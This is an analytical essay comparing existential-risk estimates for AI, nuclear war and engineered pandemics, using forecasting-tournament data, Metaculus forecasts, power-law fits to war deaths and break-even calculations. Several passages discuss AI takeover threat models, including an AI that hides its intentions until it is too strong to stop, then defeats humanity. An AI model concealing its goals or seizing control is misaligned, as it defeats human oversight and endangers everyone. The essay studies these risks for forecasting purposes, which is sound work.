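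In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. The organisers defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and the experts' was 6% and 7%. Like Ord's 20% for AI, these estimates are conditional on the arrival of a technology. They shouldn't replace the 18% or the 25%, which are conditional on a disaster that has already killed a tenth of humanity.

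### When the answer is more than 100%

Dividing Ord's 3.3% estimate of existential risk from engineered pandemics by the tournament's probabilities of an engineered-pathogen catastrophe gives impossible conditional probabilities of 417% for superforecasters and 111% for biorisk experts. Ord must therefore think such a catastrophe is more likely than these forecasters do, unless an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity's potential without killing a tenth of people.

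Ord's 3.3% covers a hundred years, but the superforecasters' and biorisk experts' forecasts cover about 78. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, his estimate comes to 2.6% over 78 years. The superforecasters' 0.8% chance of a catastrophe is still far too low to be consistent with that. The biorisk experts' 3% is now just high enough, but only if 87% of such catastrophes would destroy humanity's potential. If Ord used the experts' conditional probability of 33%, he would have to put the chance of a catastrophe at about 8%.

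A lower threshold changes the result again. In the main tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of people within five years, and biorisk experts gave 10.25%. Dividing 2.6% by these gives 65% and 25%, which are both valid probabilities. But a pandemic that meets this threshold might kill only 80 million people, and a 65% chance that it would end humanity's potential is hard to believe.

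The same test is less conclusive for AI. Ord's 10% per century becomes 7.9% over 78 years, nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. But people could permanently lose control to AI without a tenth of them dying, so the gap doesn't prove that Ord thinks mass deaths from AI are more likely than the superforecasters do.

### The 2008 conference survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) allows the same division. It asked participants at the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risk Conference for the chance of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths and extinction before 2100. A billion people were then about 15% of humanity, so the billion-death threshold is close to the tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

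| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction given 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

The ranking of AI and nuclear war also reverses in this survey, 14 years before the tournament. The respondents thought nuclear wars were twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Their median estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear wars were identical at both lower levels of harm, so pandemics rank above nuclear war for extinction only because their conditional probability is higher.

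The 100% for AI shouldn't be taken literally. It means that the two medians were equal, which could happen even if some respondents thought a billion deaths more likely than extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. If that happened more often for extinction than for a billion deaths, the conditional probabilities in the table are too high. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt.

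### Grilo's calculation from Metaculus forecasts

Vasco Grilo combined forecasts of deaths with a model of what would happen to the survivors. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, started from a series of questions on Metaculus. Tamay, in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, describes how he began the series in 2018 and defined a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the population within five years. Grilo then proceeded as follows for each hazard:

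1. He took the Metaculus users' forecasts for this century of a population loss of at least 10%, and of at least 95%.
2. He estimated the chance of extinction after losses of different sizes from Rodriguez's guesses about whether survivors of a collapse would die out.
3. He raised or lowered that chance according to how likely he thought the hazard was to damage infrastructure or the climate.
4. He multiplied the chance of each range of losses by the chance of extinction in that range, and added the results.

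| Hazard | Chance of losing 10–95% of people | Chance of losing over 95% | Extinction given a loss over 95% | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.40% | 7.20% | 39% | 2.84% |
| Nuclear war | 9.22% | 0.38% | 43% | 0.30% |
| Synthetic biology | 8.74% | 0.86% | 25% | 0.22% |

For AI, 7.20% × 38.6% gives 2.78%, and smaller losses add the other 0.06%.

All three hazards have the same 9.6% chance of killing at least 10% of people. AI ranks as about ten times as dangerous as nuclear war only because 75% of AI catastrophes kill more than 95% of people, compared with 4% of nuclear ones and 9% of biological ones. Rodriguez's guesses about survivors slightly reduce that lead, because the chance of extinction after a loss of more than 95% is lower for AI than for nuclear war.

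Two of the results are a reason to treat the totals with caution. Grilo also applied his method to catastrophes of any kind and got a 1.77% chance of extinction, but he got 2.84% for AI alone. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so the Metaculus forecasts he used must be inconsistent with each other.

About 0.05 of the nuclear figure's 0.30 percentage points come from cases in which fewer than 10% of people die. Grilo gave these cases a 90.4% probability, the remainder after the larger losses, so they must include all the centuries with no nuclear war. Yet he assumed that a third of them would involve both major infrastructure damage and major climate change. Without these cases, the nuclear total would be about 0.25%, still slightly above the total for synthetic biology.

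### Should AI have the same recovery factor?

Grilo used one set of guesses about survivors for every hazard and adjusted it only for damage to infrastructure and the climate. That is reasonable for wars and pandemics but less so for AI, because Rodriguez's study assumed that the disaster was over, and an AI that had killed 95% of people might still be active.

The post on Astral Codex Ten lists three ways an AI could kill many people but not everyone. People might fight the AI and win. A less capable system might cause a disaster but be unable to kill the survivors, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon. Or an AI might defeat humanity and let the survivors live. Rodriguez's guesses fit the first two cases but not the third, where the survivors would depend more on the AI's goals than on their food supplies.

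Suppose half of the AI catastrophes that kill over 95% of people leave behind an AI that then kills the survivors, and Grilo's 39% applies to the other half. The chance of extinction after such a catastrophe rises to 69%, and the total probability of extinction from AI rises from 2.84% to about 5%. If the AI always killed the survivors, the total would be about 7.3%. Using a recovery factor from other hazards therefore probably makes Grilo's AI figure too low, and correcting it would widen AI's lead over the other risks.

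Grilo's total also leaves out cases where an AI wins but lets the survivors live. A reader estimating existential risk from AI would have to add those cases, weighted by the probability that the outcome is permanent.

### Forecasts made since 2022

Newer forecasts change the chance of an AI catastrophe more than the conditional probability. Between summer 2022 and summer 2023, the Metaculus estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. If the superforecasters had raised their estimate in the same proportion, it would have gone from 2.13% to about 5.3%, above their 4% for nuclear weapons. AI would then have led at both levels of harm, and the reversal would have disappeared. But when the Institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

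The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. This is some reason to prefer the AI experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe to the superforecasters' 2.13%, but it is much weaker evidence about how many people would survive one.

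An informal document by Arepo, Grilo and colleagues lists a later pair of Metaculus forecasts, from March 2024. Users gave a 36% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 2% chance of extinction by 2100, which implies a 5.6% chance of extinction given such a fall. The superforecasters' medians for all hazards together were about 9% and 1%, which implies 11%. Metaculus users therefore considered catastrophe four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but half as likely to end in extinction. Neither pair separates the hazards, so neither can be used to rank them.

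The same document has a rare direct forecast of recovery. Metaculus users gave a 69% chance that the population would exceed a billion by 3000 if it fell below 400 million by 2100. The other 31% is not a value for r, because it includes cases where everyone dies in the disaster and slow recoveries that reach a billion after 3000. A population of a billion also might not have regained modern industry.

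### Medians and missing outcomes

Dividing one group's median by another median from the same group does not give the group's typical belief. Take three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 4% | 0.04% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Median | 4% | 0.1% | 1% |

Dividing the medians gives 0.1% ÷ 4% = 2.5%, which none of the three forecasters believes. The median of their conditional probabilities is 1%. Dividing the average chance of extinction by the average chance of catastrophe gives 6.9%, which is the right figure for a reader who wants to give each forecaster's probabilities equal weight. The choice of method could matter just as much with real forecasts, so the tournament's 18% for AI is best read as somewhere in the tens of percent or a little below.

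Asking forecasters for the conditional probability directly avoids dividing one forecast by another. An analysis on Metaculus used forecasts of this kind, multiplying each hazard's chance of catastrophe by the chance of near-extinction given that catastrophe. This gave a total chance of near-extinction of 3.64%, assuming the hazards are independent. However, Metaculus defines "near-extinction" as a loss of at least 95% of the population, which today would leave up to 400 million people alive.

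Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. One commenter on the Institute's announcement cited a survey in which members of the public gave extinction estimates six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute thought the tournament's participants were less affected, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But if the wording lowers extinction forecasts more than catastrophe forecasts, it also lowers the conditional probability.

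The larger omission is unrecoverable collapse. The superforecasters' 1.9% for nuclear weapons covers only extinction, while about half of Ord's similar figure, 2% for a full-scale war, seems to come from collapses that are never reversed. Suppose 10% of the tournament's nuclear catastrophes caused a collapse with survivors, and 10% of those collapses were permanent. That would add 4% × 10% × 10% = 0.04% to the superforecasters' 0.074%, for a total existential risk of about 0.11%. If half of the catastrophes caused a collapse and half of those were permanent, they would add 1%, and nearly all of the total would come from permanent collapses, which the extinction question left out.

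## Replacing a single product with a distribution of severity

The tournament asked about only two levels of harm, but wars and pandemics vary widely in severity, and the chance that humanity never recovers rises steeply with the share of people who die. Rodriguez thought extinction exceedingly unlikely after the loss of half the population, but more likely than not if fewer than 8,000 people survived. A single conditional probability of non-recovery has to cover every case in between. It gives the right total if it is an average weighted by how likely each level of severity is, but an analyst who chooses it by picturing a typical war will usually set it too low.

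The alternative is a severity distribution, which gives the probability of each level of harm once the event has happened. The risk is then

risk = P(event) × Σ [P(band | event) × P(existential catastrophe | band)]

where Σ means adding up the results for every band of severity. The last factor covers both extinction and a collapse without recovery.

### An invented example

Suppose a certain kind of war has a 5% chance of happening this century, and an analyst groups such wars by the share of the world's population they kill.

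| Share of people killed | Chance, given war | Chance of existential catastrophe in this band | Product | Share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–50% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.025% | 5% |
| 50–90% | 4% | 5% | 0.2% | 43% |
| 90–99% | 0.9% | 20% | 0.18% | 39% |
| Over 99% | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% | 13% |
| All wars | 100% | | 0.465% | 100% |

The total risk is 5% × 0.465% = 0.023%, or about 1 in 4,300. The one in twenty wars that kill more than half of humanity account for 95% of that risk.

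An analyst who used only the average severity would underestimate the risk. If wars in the lowest band kill 2.5% of people on average, and wars in every other band kill the midpoint of that band, the average war kills 13%. That falls in the 10–50% band, where the chance of existential catastrophe is 0.1%, so the estimated risk is 5% × 0.1% = 0.005%. This is less than a quarter of the true total, because it leaves out the rare, more severe wars that account for most of the risk.

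The average also barely changes when those wars become more common. If one war in a hundred moved from the 10–50% band to the 90–99% band, the average share killed would rise only from 13.0% to 13.6%, but the risk would rise by 43%.

A severity distribution also makes the definition of the event less important. Suppose the analyst starts from a 25% chance of a war of any size, and only one in five of those wars is the kind in the table. The other four fifths go into the lowest band, the probability of each higher band falls to a fifth of what it was, and the total is still 0.023%.

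The example's 0.465% is well below the 2% that Ord gave for a full-scale nuclear war. Moving enough wars from the lowest band to the highest to reach 2% would mean that about one war in forty kills over 99% of people.

### What past wars suggest about the largest ones

No war has been deadly enough to fall in the top bands, so researchers estimate the probability of such a war by fitting a curve to past wars and extending it. They usually use a power law, which the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-20th century. Under a power law, the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), and a smaller α makes very large wars more likely.

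In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested Richardson's idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law with an α of 1.53 fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Under this fit, the chance that a war kills at least x people falls as x^(−0.53), so raising x tenfold makes such wars only about 3.4 times as rare.

Clauset also asked whether large wars have become less likely since 1945. Such wars started about half as often between 1940 and 2003 as between 1823 and 1939, but a model in which the underlying risk never changes produces a period this peaceful 62% of the time. The lower rate would have to last roughly another hundred years to count as good evidence of a change. If the risk is constant, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

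Clauset did not extend his curve to human extinction in that study, but the calculation is short:

1. The Second World War caused about 16.6 million battle deaths, and eight billion is 481 times as many.
2. 481^(−0.53) is 3.8%, so about 1 in 26 wars at least as deadly as the Second World War would kill at least eight billion people.
3. Multiplying by the 43% gives 1.6% per century, or slightly more because a century could contain several such wars.

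Clare and Martin's *How bad could a war get?* reports a similar result from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose power law gives each war a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing eight billion deaths. At one new war every two years, the cumulative chance by 2100 is about 1.2%.

These results depend heavily on α. The studies Clare and Martin reviewed gave values from 1.35 to 1.74. At the lower value, 1 in 9 wars as deadly as the Second World War would kill eight billion people, and at the higher value, 1 in 97 would. Only two of the studies tested other curves, and both found some that fitted the data. One of the two studies compared the fits and found no reason to prefer the power law.

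A power law also has no upper limit, so it assigns some probability to wars that kill more people than exist. Under a power law, a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity is as likely to kill everyone as a war that kills at least one million people is to kill ten million. With Clauset's α, that probability is 30%.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, dealt with the second problem by stretching the scale. Their data covered 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They replaced each death toll y with

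z = L − H × log[(H − y) ÷ (H − L)]

where L is the smallest toll counted and H is the world's population. For ordinary wars z is almost the same as y, but as y approaches H, z goes to infinity. They fitted a heavy-tailed curve to z and then converted back, so that no war could kill more than everyone.

After adjusting past tolls to today's population, Cirillo and Taleb estimated that conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths would kill 36.9 million people on average, compared with an average of 17.7 million in the historical record. A record of this length will usually miss the rarest and largest events, so its average is too low. A later version of the work, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), gives a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for the exponent corresponding to Clauset's 0.53.

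The table below compares what the curves imply about a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The figures for both fitted curves are calculated from the published parameters, and the last column uses the existential probabilities from the invented example.

| Distribution | Chance it kills over half | Chance it kills over 99% | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 17% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
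| Power law with Clauset's α | 43% | 30% | 19% |
| Cirillo and Taleb's bounded curve | 31% | 9% | 7.5% |

The rows differ only because their tails have different shapes. According to Cirillo and Taleb, no conflict has killed more than 19% of the world's people, so there are no data to test either curve in the range that matters most. The 9% depends on how Cirillo and Taleb chose to stretch the scale near its upper end.

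### The tail of pandemic deaths

Less of this work treats pandemics separately. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) finds an α of about 1.48 for disasters, close to the values for war. But this figure combines epidemics with floods, droughts, volcanic eruptions, transport accidents and other disasters, so it may not describe epidemics well.

Extending the curve to extinction also gives an implausibly high risk. Ord's list of the worst pandemics suggests a 35% chance per century of one that kills at least 5% of people. With an α of 1.48, 24% of those would kill everyone, which makes the risk of extinction about 8% per century. At that rate, humanity would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of surviving 100 centuries, and it has survived about 2,000. Early humans lived in smaller and more scattered groups, which protected them, but the gap is so large that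 the curve for natural pandemics must bend downwards somewhere before extinction.

That argument doesn't work for engineered pandemics, because humanity has no long record of surviving them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended power laws for terrorism and war to engineered pandemics, but they had to guess the chance of extinction after the very largest attacks.

### Grilo's estimates for war and nuclear war

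In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo took each year's combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of the world's population, and assumed that civilians died in equal numbers. He then fitted 111 types of curve, instead of just one, to the worst tenth of the years. Many fitted almost equally well but gave very different chances of extinction.

| Method | Chance that war causes extinction, per year | Per century |
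|---|---|---|
| Median of the 100 best-fitting curves | 1 in 16 trillion | 1 in 160 billion |
| Mean of the same 100 curves | 0.132% | 12% |
| Power law alone | 0.0122% | 1.2% |
| Generalised Pareto curve alone | 0 | 0 |

The generalised Pareto is a more flexible relative of the power law that can reach zero. Grilo preferred the median because, he argued, low estimates barely affect the mean, since one high estimate can outweigh dozens of tiny ones. For example, the 33 best-fitting curves all gave tiny risks or none, and adding a 34th, at 0.0219%, raised the mean to about 1 in 155,000.

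Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of deaths from an AI takeover appeared earlier, argued in the comments for something closer to the mean. If several curves are equally plausible and the data can't separate them, the overall probability is their average, weighted by each curve's chance of being right. Grilo accepted this in theory, but thought extreme curves should get less weight.

Greenblatt's argument is stronger. Grilo can reasonably distrust the power law, but taking the median gives it almost no influence, however plausible it is. Even if the power law has only a 1% chance of being right, the risk is at least 1.2 in a million per year, about 19 million times Grilo's preferred figure.

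Grilo also had a better reason for distrusting the high estimates: a curve with a yearly extinction risk of about 0.0122% implies that at least 14.8% of wars that kill a tenth of humanity in a year would kill everyone, which he considered far too high. Stephen Clare thought 14.8% was high but "not ludicrously high". He suggested that his own power-law estimate, about a 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century, might be about ten times too high. The tournament superforecasters' figures imply a 1.9% chance of extinction after a nuclear catastrophe, about an eighth of the 14.8%, so they would probably agree that the power law overstates the risk.

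For nuclear war, Grilo combined the result from past wars with a separate estimate:

1. The yearly chance that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war is 1.31%, based on a Metaculus forecast.
2. If that happens, there is a 4.22% chance that the world can't produce enough food. This comes from a simulation of the number of detonations, their targets, the soot and the effect on crops.
3. If food runs short, the chance of extinction is 1 in a million.

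The product is about 1 in 1.8 billion per year. He then took the geometric mean of this and his figure for wars in general, multiplying the two and taking the square root, and got about 6 in a trillion per year.

The result depends mostly on the third step, for which Grilo chose 1 in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. One commenter objected that this is the chance of dying out in an ordinary year, not in a year of worldwide famine. Grilo replied that people are normally much safer than other mammals and would become about as vulnerable as a typical species only when they lacked food. That is possible, but he had no evidence that the two probabilities are equal.

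Luke Oman guessed that a very severe nuclear winter would have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. Using the higher figure in step 3, and leaving out the geometric mean, gives a risk of about 1 in 180,000 per century. That is thousands of times Grilo's figure but about 90 times lower than the 1 in 2,000 chance of direct extinction that Ord's remarks imply. So a reader can reject Grilo's method and still think Ord's figure is too high.

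### Dangers that past wars do not contain

The most serious objection to all these fits is that the wars in the data did not involve the mechanisms people now fear, such as a nuclear winter or a pathogen designed to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* argues more generally that extinction would require events that were either very improbable in the past or unprecedented.

Clare raised a version of this objection with Grilo. He thought the Second World War was so deadly partly because new weapons and a more connected world had made deadlier wars possible, and that further changes since then had shifted the distribution again. About a third of the data comes from wars before 1900, when a war of that scale across several continents was impossible.

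Grilo replied that he saw no clear trend over the past 600 years in the share of people who die in conflicts, despite much better weapons. He also cited an estimate that the area nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962. Finally, he argued that countries that become better at causing damage usually also become better at preventing it.

The first reply shows that better weapons don't automatically make wars deadlier, but it is much weaker evidence about a weapon that countries have hardly used. The fall in the area that arsenals could destroy is more relevant, but nuclear winter depends on soot as well as on the area destroyed, and arsenals could grow again.

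Another commenter argued that the method, if applied to deaths from asteroid impacts over the past 200 years, would make an impact that killed a billion people look almost impossible, even though astronomers know from other evidence that large impacts happen. Grilo answered that his war data came much closer to the event he was predicting. The worst year of war killed about 0.3% of humanity, so extinction would be about 330 times as severe, but it would be at least ten million times as severe as the worst year for asteroids. He added that detailed models also find the risk of extinction from asteroids to be tiny. The first answer is fair, but the second is about extinction, and the commenter had asked about a billion deaths.

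Extending a severity distribution far beyond its data can make the result very unreliable. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, extends a power law from over 13,000 terrorist attacks to human extinction and gets a 3 in a billion chance over 50 years. Titotal advises readers not to take the number very seriously. The power law held over a thousandfold range of death tolls, but reaching extinction meant extending it by a factor of ten million. If the curve bent down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

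There are also reasons to expect the tail of war deaths to fall off faster at the extreme. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours pointed out that people would be unlikely to go on fighting after 90% of them had died. Clare and Martin also describe the arguments that public pressure to stop grows as a war draws in more people, and that enormous wars may be too complicated to manage. They were not fully convinced by either, and concluded that the limits of modern weapons no longer rule out extinction.

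All three reasons for a bend apply to wars in which the deaths stop when the fighting does. A nuclear winter or a contagious pathogen would keep killing people after a ceasefire. Past wars are therefore useful for estimating how often wars grow large, but the top bands need a separate estimate for each mechanism. Clauset, who commented on Grilo's draft, was blunter about relying on the curves alone: "these calculations are fun, but they are not science."

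### Whether AI catastrophes come in smaller sizes

In a forum discussion of Ord's estimates, one commenter argued that if engineered pandemics or unforeseen technologies had a 3% chance of causing extinction, smaller disasters of the same kind should be much more common, but nobody has seen them. Another replied that some hazards have no common smaller versions. An AI with the means and motive to kill a tenth of humanity would probably have the means and motive to kill everyone.

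If that is right, the severity of AI failures has two peaks, because most failures do little harm, a few end in a complete takeover, and hardly any fall in between. A single product could then describe AI better than it describes war, provided the event is defined as the takeover itself.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious loss of control over AI this century. People contain 90% of such losses with almost no deaths, and the other 10% become complete takeovers, of which 80% are permanent. The risk of a permanent takeover is then 20% × 10% × 80% = 1.6%. Starting from the 2% chance of a takeover gives the same answer, 2% × 80%. But average severity would mislead even more here than it does for war. If a takeover kills half of all people, the average loss of control kills 5% of humanity, which describes neither outcome and understates the danger of a takeover.

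The main argument for two peaks in severity is that a capable AI would have reason to hide its intentions until it was too strong to stop, and so would avoid limited attacks. Some forecasts fit this pattern. The Metaculus figures in Grilo's 2022 calculation imply that if an AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people, there is a 75% chance that it kills more than 95%. For a nuclear catastrophe, the corresponding chance is 5%, according to a Metaculus forecast that Grilo cites.

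Other evidence, however, suggests that AI disasters could fall between the extremes. The tournament's superforecasters implied that only 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. Some disasters could also be of almost any size, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or a system disabling power grids by mistake. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are arguably small versions of a loss of control, though they don't show that medium-sized ones are likely.

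A more general reply in the forum discussion was that new technologies usually cause small accidents before large ones, so smaller AI disasters may not have happened yet. But their absence so far is weak evidence for either view, because current systems may lack the abilities that would make a large disaster possible. For the same reason, titotal thinks a curve fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction and would be of little use for predicting the risk from future systems.

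A single product can still work for AI even if medium-sized disasters are fairly common. Suppose that, in the invented example, a further 5% of serious losses of control kill between 50% and 90% of people without a takeover, and that people contain only 85%. With the 5% existential probability from the war table, these disasters add 20% × 5% × 5% = 0.05% to the 1.6% from takeovers. But if only 0.1% of serious losses of control led to takeovers, the takeover route would fall to 0.016%, and medium-sized disasters would make up about three quarters of the total.

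Deaths are a poor measure of severity for AI, because a takeover that killed nobody could still be permanent. A severity distribution for AI would need bands based on how much control people lose and for how long. Bands based on deaths could still be used for an AI-assisted pandemic or nuclear war, but an analyst should count each such event under only one hazard.

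## Calculating the probabilities at which the ranking would change

A reader who has split a risk figure into its factors can work out how far one factor would have to move before two hazards changed places. The value at which they tie is the break-even probability. If hazard A ranks above hazard B, they carry equal risk when

P(existential catastrophe | event B) = risk of A ÷ P(event B)

The invented disaster from the first section had a 20% chance of happening and a total risk of 0.8%. To tie with a hazard with a 1% risk, its conditional existential probability would have to rise from 4% to 1% ÷ 20% = 5%. If its 1% chance of direct extinction and 10% chance of collapse stayed the same, the non-recovery probability would have to rise from 30% to (5% − 1%) ÷ 10% = 40%.

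The conditional probability has to grow by the same multiple as the total, here 1.25, which readers can calculate from the ranking itself. Dividing the risk of A by the chance of event B gives the break-even probability. If the risk of A is greater than the chance of event B, this probability is above 100%, and no belief about the aftermath of B can make the two risks equal.

### Nuclear war against AI

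Ord puts AI risk at 10% and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, so the break-even probability is 10% ÷ 5% = 200%. Even if every such war ended humanity's potential, nuclear risk would be 5%, half his AI figure. Raising only the non-recovery probability could increase nuclear risk to at most 0.55%.

Ranking nuclear war first therefore requires a lower AI figure, a higher chance of war, or both. For each case, the table shows the conditional probability at which nuclear war would rank first. The last column instead keeps Ord's 2% and shows the chance of war required.

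| AI risk | Break-even if the chance of war is 5% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% | Chance of war needed at Ord's 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200% | 100% | 20% | 500% |
| 2% | 40% | 20% | 4% | 100% |
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 50% |

The middle row uses the AI figure that Ord said was not very different from his own. With a 5% chance of nuclear war, 40% of such wars would have to end humanity's potential for the nuclear risk to match the AI risk, which is 20 times the share he gave. If 1% of wars kill everyone, the chance of collapse multiplied by the chance of non-recovery has to be 39%. If half of all collapses were permanent, the chance of collapse would have to be 78%, or 38% at an AI risk of 1%.

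The 50% column makes nuclear war seem closer to changing rank than it is, because a probability that high includes wars of any size, while Ord's 2% applies only to full-scale wars.

Pessimism about recovery can reverse the order by itself only if AI risk is below 0.55%.

### Engineered pandemics against AI

Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is a third of his AI figure, so the conditional probability of non-recovery from a pandemic would have to triple to match it. Whether it could triple without exceeding 1 depends on p, the chance of a civilisation-threatening engineered pandemic, which Ord never stated.

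| p | Conditional probability implied by Ord's 3.3% | Break-even with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 200% |
| 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 33% | 10% | 30% |

The tie is impossible if p is below 10%. If p is 20%, a tie requires half of all such pandemics to end humanity's potential. Tripling is within the range Ord gives for his own estimates. He writes in the caption to his table, which Aird quotes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

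For pandemics, unlike nuclear war, the non-recovery probability r might be enough to change the order. If Ord's working assumption for nuclear war also holds here, the 3.3% consists of a 1.67% chance of direct extinction and a 16.7% chance of collapse, and the total reaches 10% when r is 50%:

1.67% + (16.7% × 50%) = 10%

A 50% chance of non-recovery is pessimistic but defensible. But r matters much less if Ord's figure is mostly direct extinction. With a 3% chance of extinction and a 3.3% chance of collapse, the total is the same at r = 10% but reaches only 6.3% at r = 100%. This split fits better with Ord's emphasis on people who want to kill everyone.

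Nuclear war would need a conditional probability of 3.3% ÷ 5% = 67% to tie with engineered pandemics. The probability could be that high, but changing r alone would not be enough. A reader who becomes more pessimistic about recovery after wars will also usually have to raise the pandemic figure.

### Lowering AI risk instead

Lowering the AI risk can produce the same ties. The AI risk becomes 10% × q, where q is the reader's probability that a loss of control to AI is permanent, divided by the probability Ord assumed. It ties with the risk from engineered pandemics at q = 1/3 and with the risk from nuclear war at q = 1%.

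If Ord assumed that every loss of control would be permanent, the first tie requires people to reverse two in three losses. Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction after a complete takeover, so if every loss were a complete takeover, survivors would have to regain control eight times out of nine. The second tie requires people to reverse 99 in 100 losses. Under Greenblatt's estimate, at most 4% of losses could then be complete takeovers, and at that limit people would have to recover from every loss that left survivors.

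A reader could believe the first of these without thinking that AI is harmless. Believing the second comes close to denying that a loss of control could last, so doubts about permanence are a much better reason to rank pandemics above AI than to rank nuclear war above AI.

### The superforecasters' ranking

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also put AI above nuclear war, but by a much smaller margin. They gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. The break-even probability is 0.38% ÷ 4% = 9.5%, about five times the 1.9% that their forecasts imply.

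Ord and the superforecasters disagree on the ratio of nuclear risk to AI risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement calculated that nuclear risk is 19.5% of AI risk for the superforecasters and 1% for Ord. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, which is wrong for AI and nuclear war.

The superforecasters' ranking is more sensitive than Ord's, only partly because of the size of the gap. Their AI risk is only about a tenth of their chance of a nuclear catastrophe, so the two risks would tie if the probability of non-recovery after such a catastrophe were about 10%. Ord's AI risk is twice his chance of a nuclear war, so nuclear risk would rank below AI risk even if non-recovery were certain.

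Other people have given conditional probabilities high enough to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) gives median conditional probabilities for several groups, including college graduates surveyed separately. The last column below is each group's conditional probability multiplied by the superforecasters' 4%.

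| Group | Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | Extinction given catastrophe | Nuclear extinction risk with a 4% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 0.07% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 2.4% | 0.10% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% | 0.28% |
| General existential-risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 0.39% |
| College graduates | 10% | 2% | 20% | 0.80% |

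Nuclear war would rank level with AI using the general existential-risk experts' non-recovery probability, and well ahead using the graduates'. But there were only about 15 general existential-risk experts, and mixing groups is risky. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons. Combining one group's pessimistic non-recovery probability for nuclear war with another's optimistic AI figure may therefore produce a pair of estimates that nobody in the tournament believed.

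The break-even probability also depends on the AI estimate. The superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts put the probability of AI extinction at 0.088%, which would lower the break-even probability to 2.2%, just above the current 1.9%. Their nuclear estimates were probably lower too, since forecasters of this kind gave lower figures for every source of extinction risk. Using the follow-up survey's estimate of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 would raise the break-even probability to 25%.

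These figures leave out unrecovered collapses, which could also close the gap if they added about 0.31 percentage points to the nuclear total. The chance of collapse multiplied by r would then have to be 7.7%, for example a 50% chance of collapse and an r of about 15%. If r were 10%, the chance of collapse would have to be 77%. But the AI figure also leaves out outcomes in which people survive but never regain control. If AI's full existential risk were 1%, as another group of superforecasters estimated for the years to 2070, the chance of collapse multiplied by r would have to be 23%.

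### Counting nuclear war as a risk factor

Ord's figure for nuclear war leaves out its role as a risk factor, and including that could also narrow the gap. He told Wiblin and colleagues that such an effect can be measured by asking how much the total existential risk would fall if the risk factor were removed. He thought that eliminating great-power war would cut his 1 in 6 total by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points. Even if nuclear weapons were responsible for all of that, nuclear war would still rank third, at half the pandemic figure and a sixth of the AI figure.

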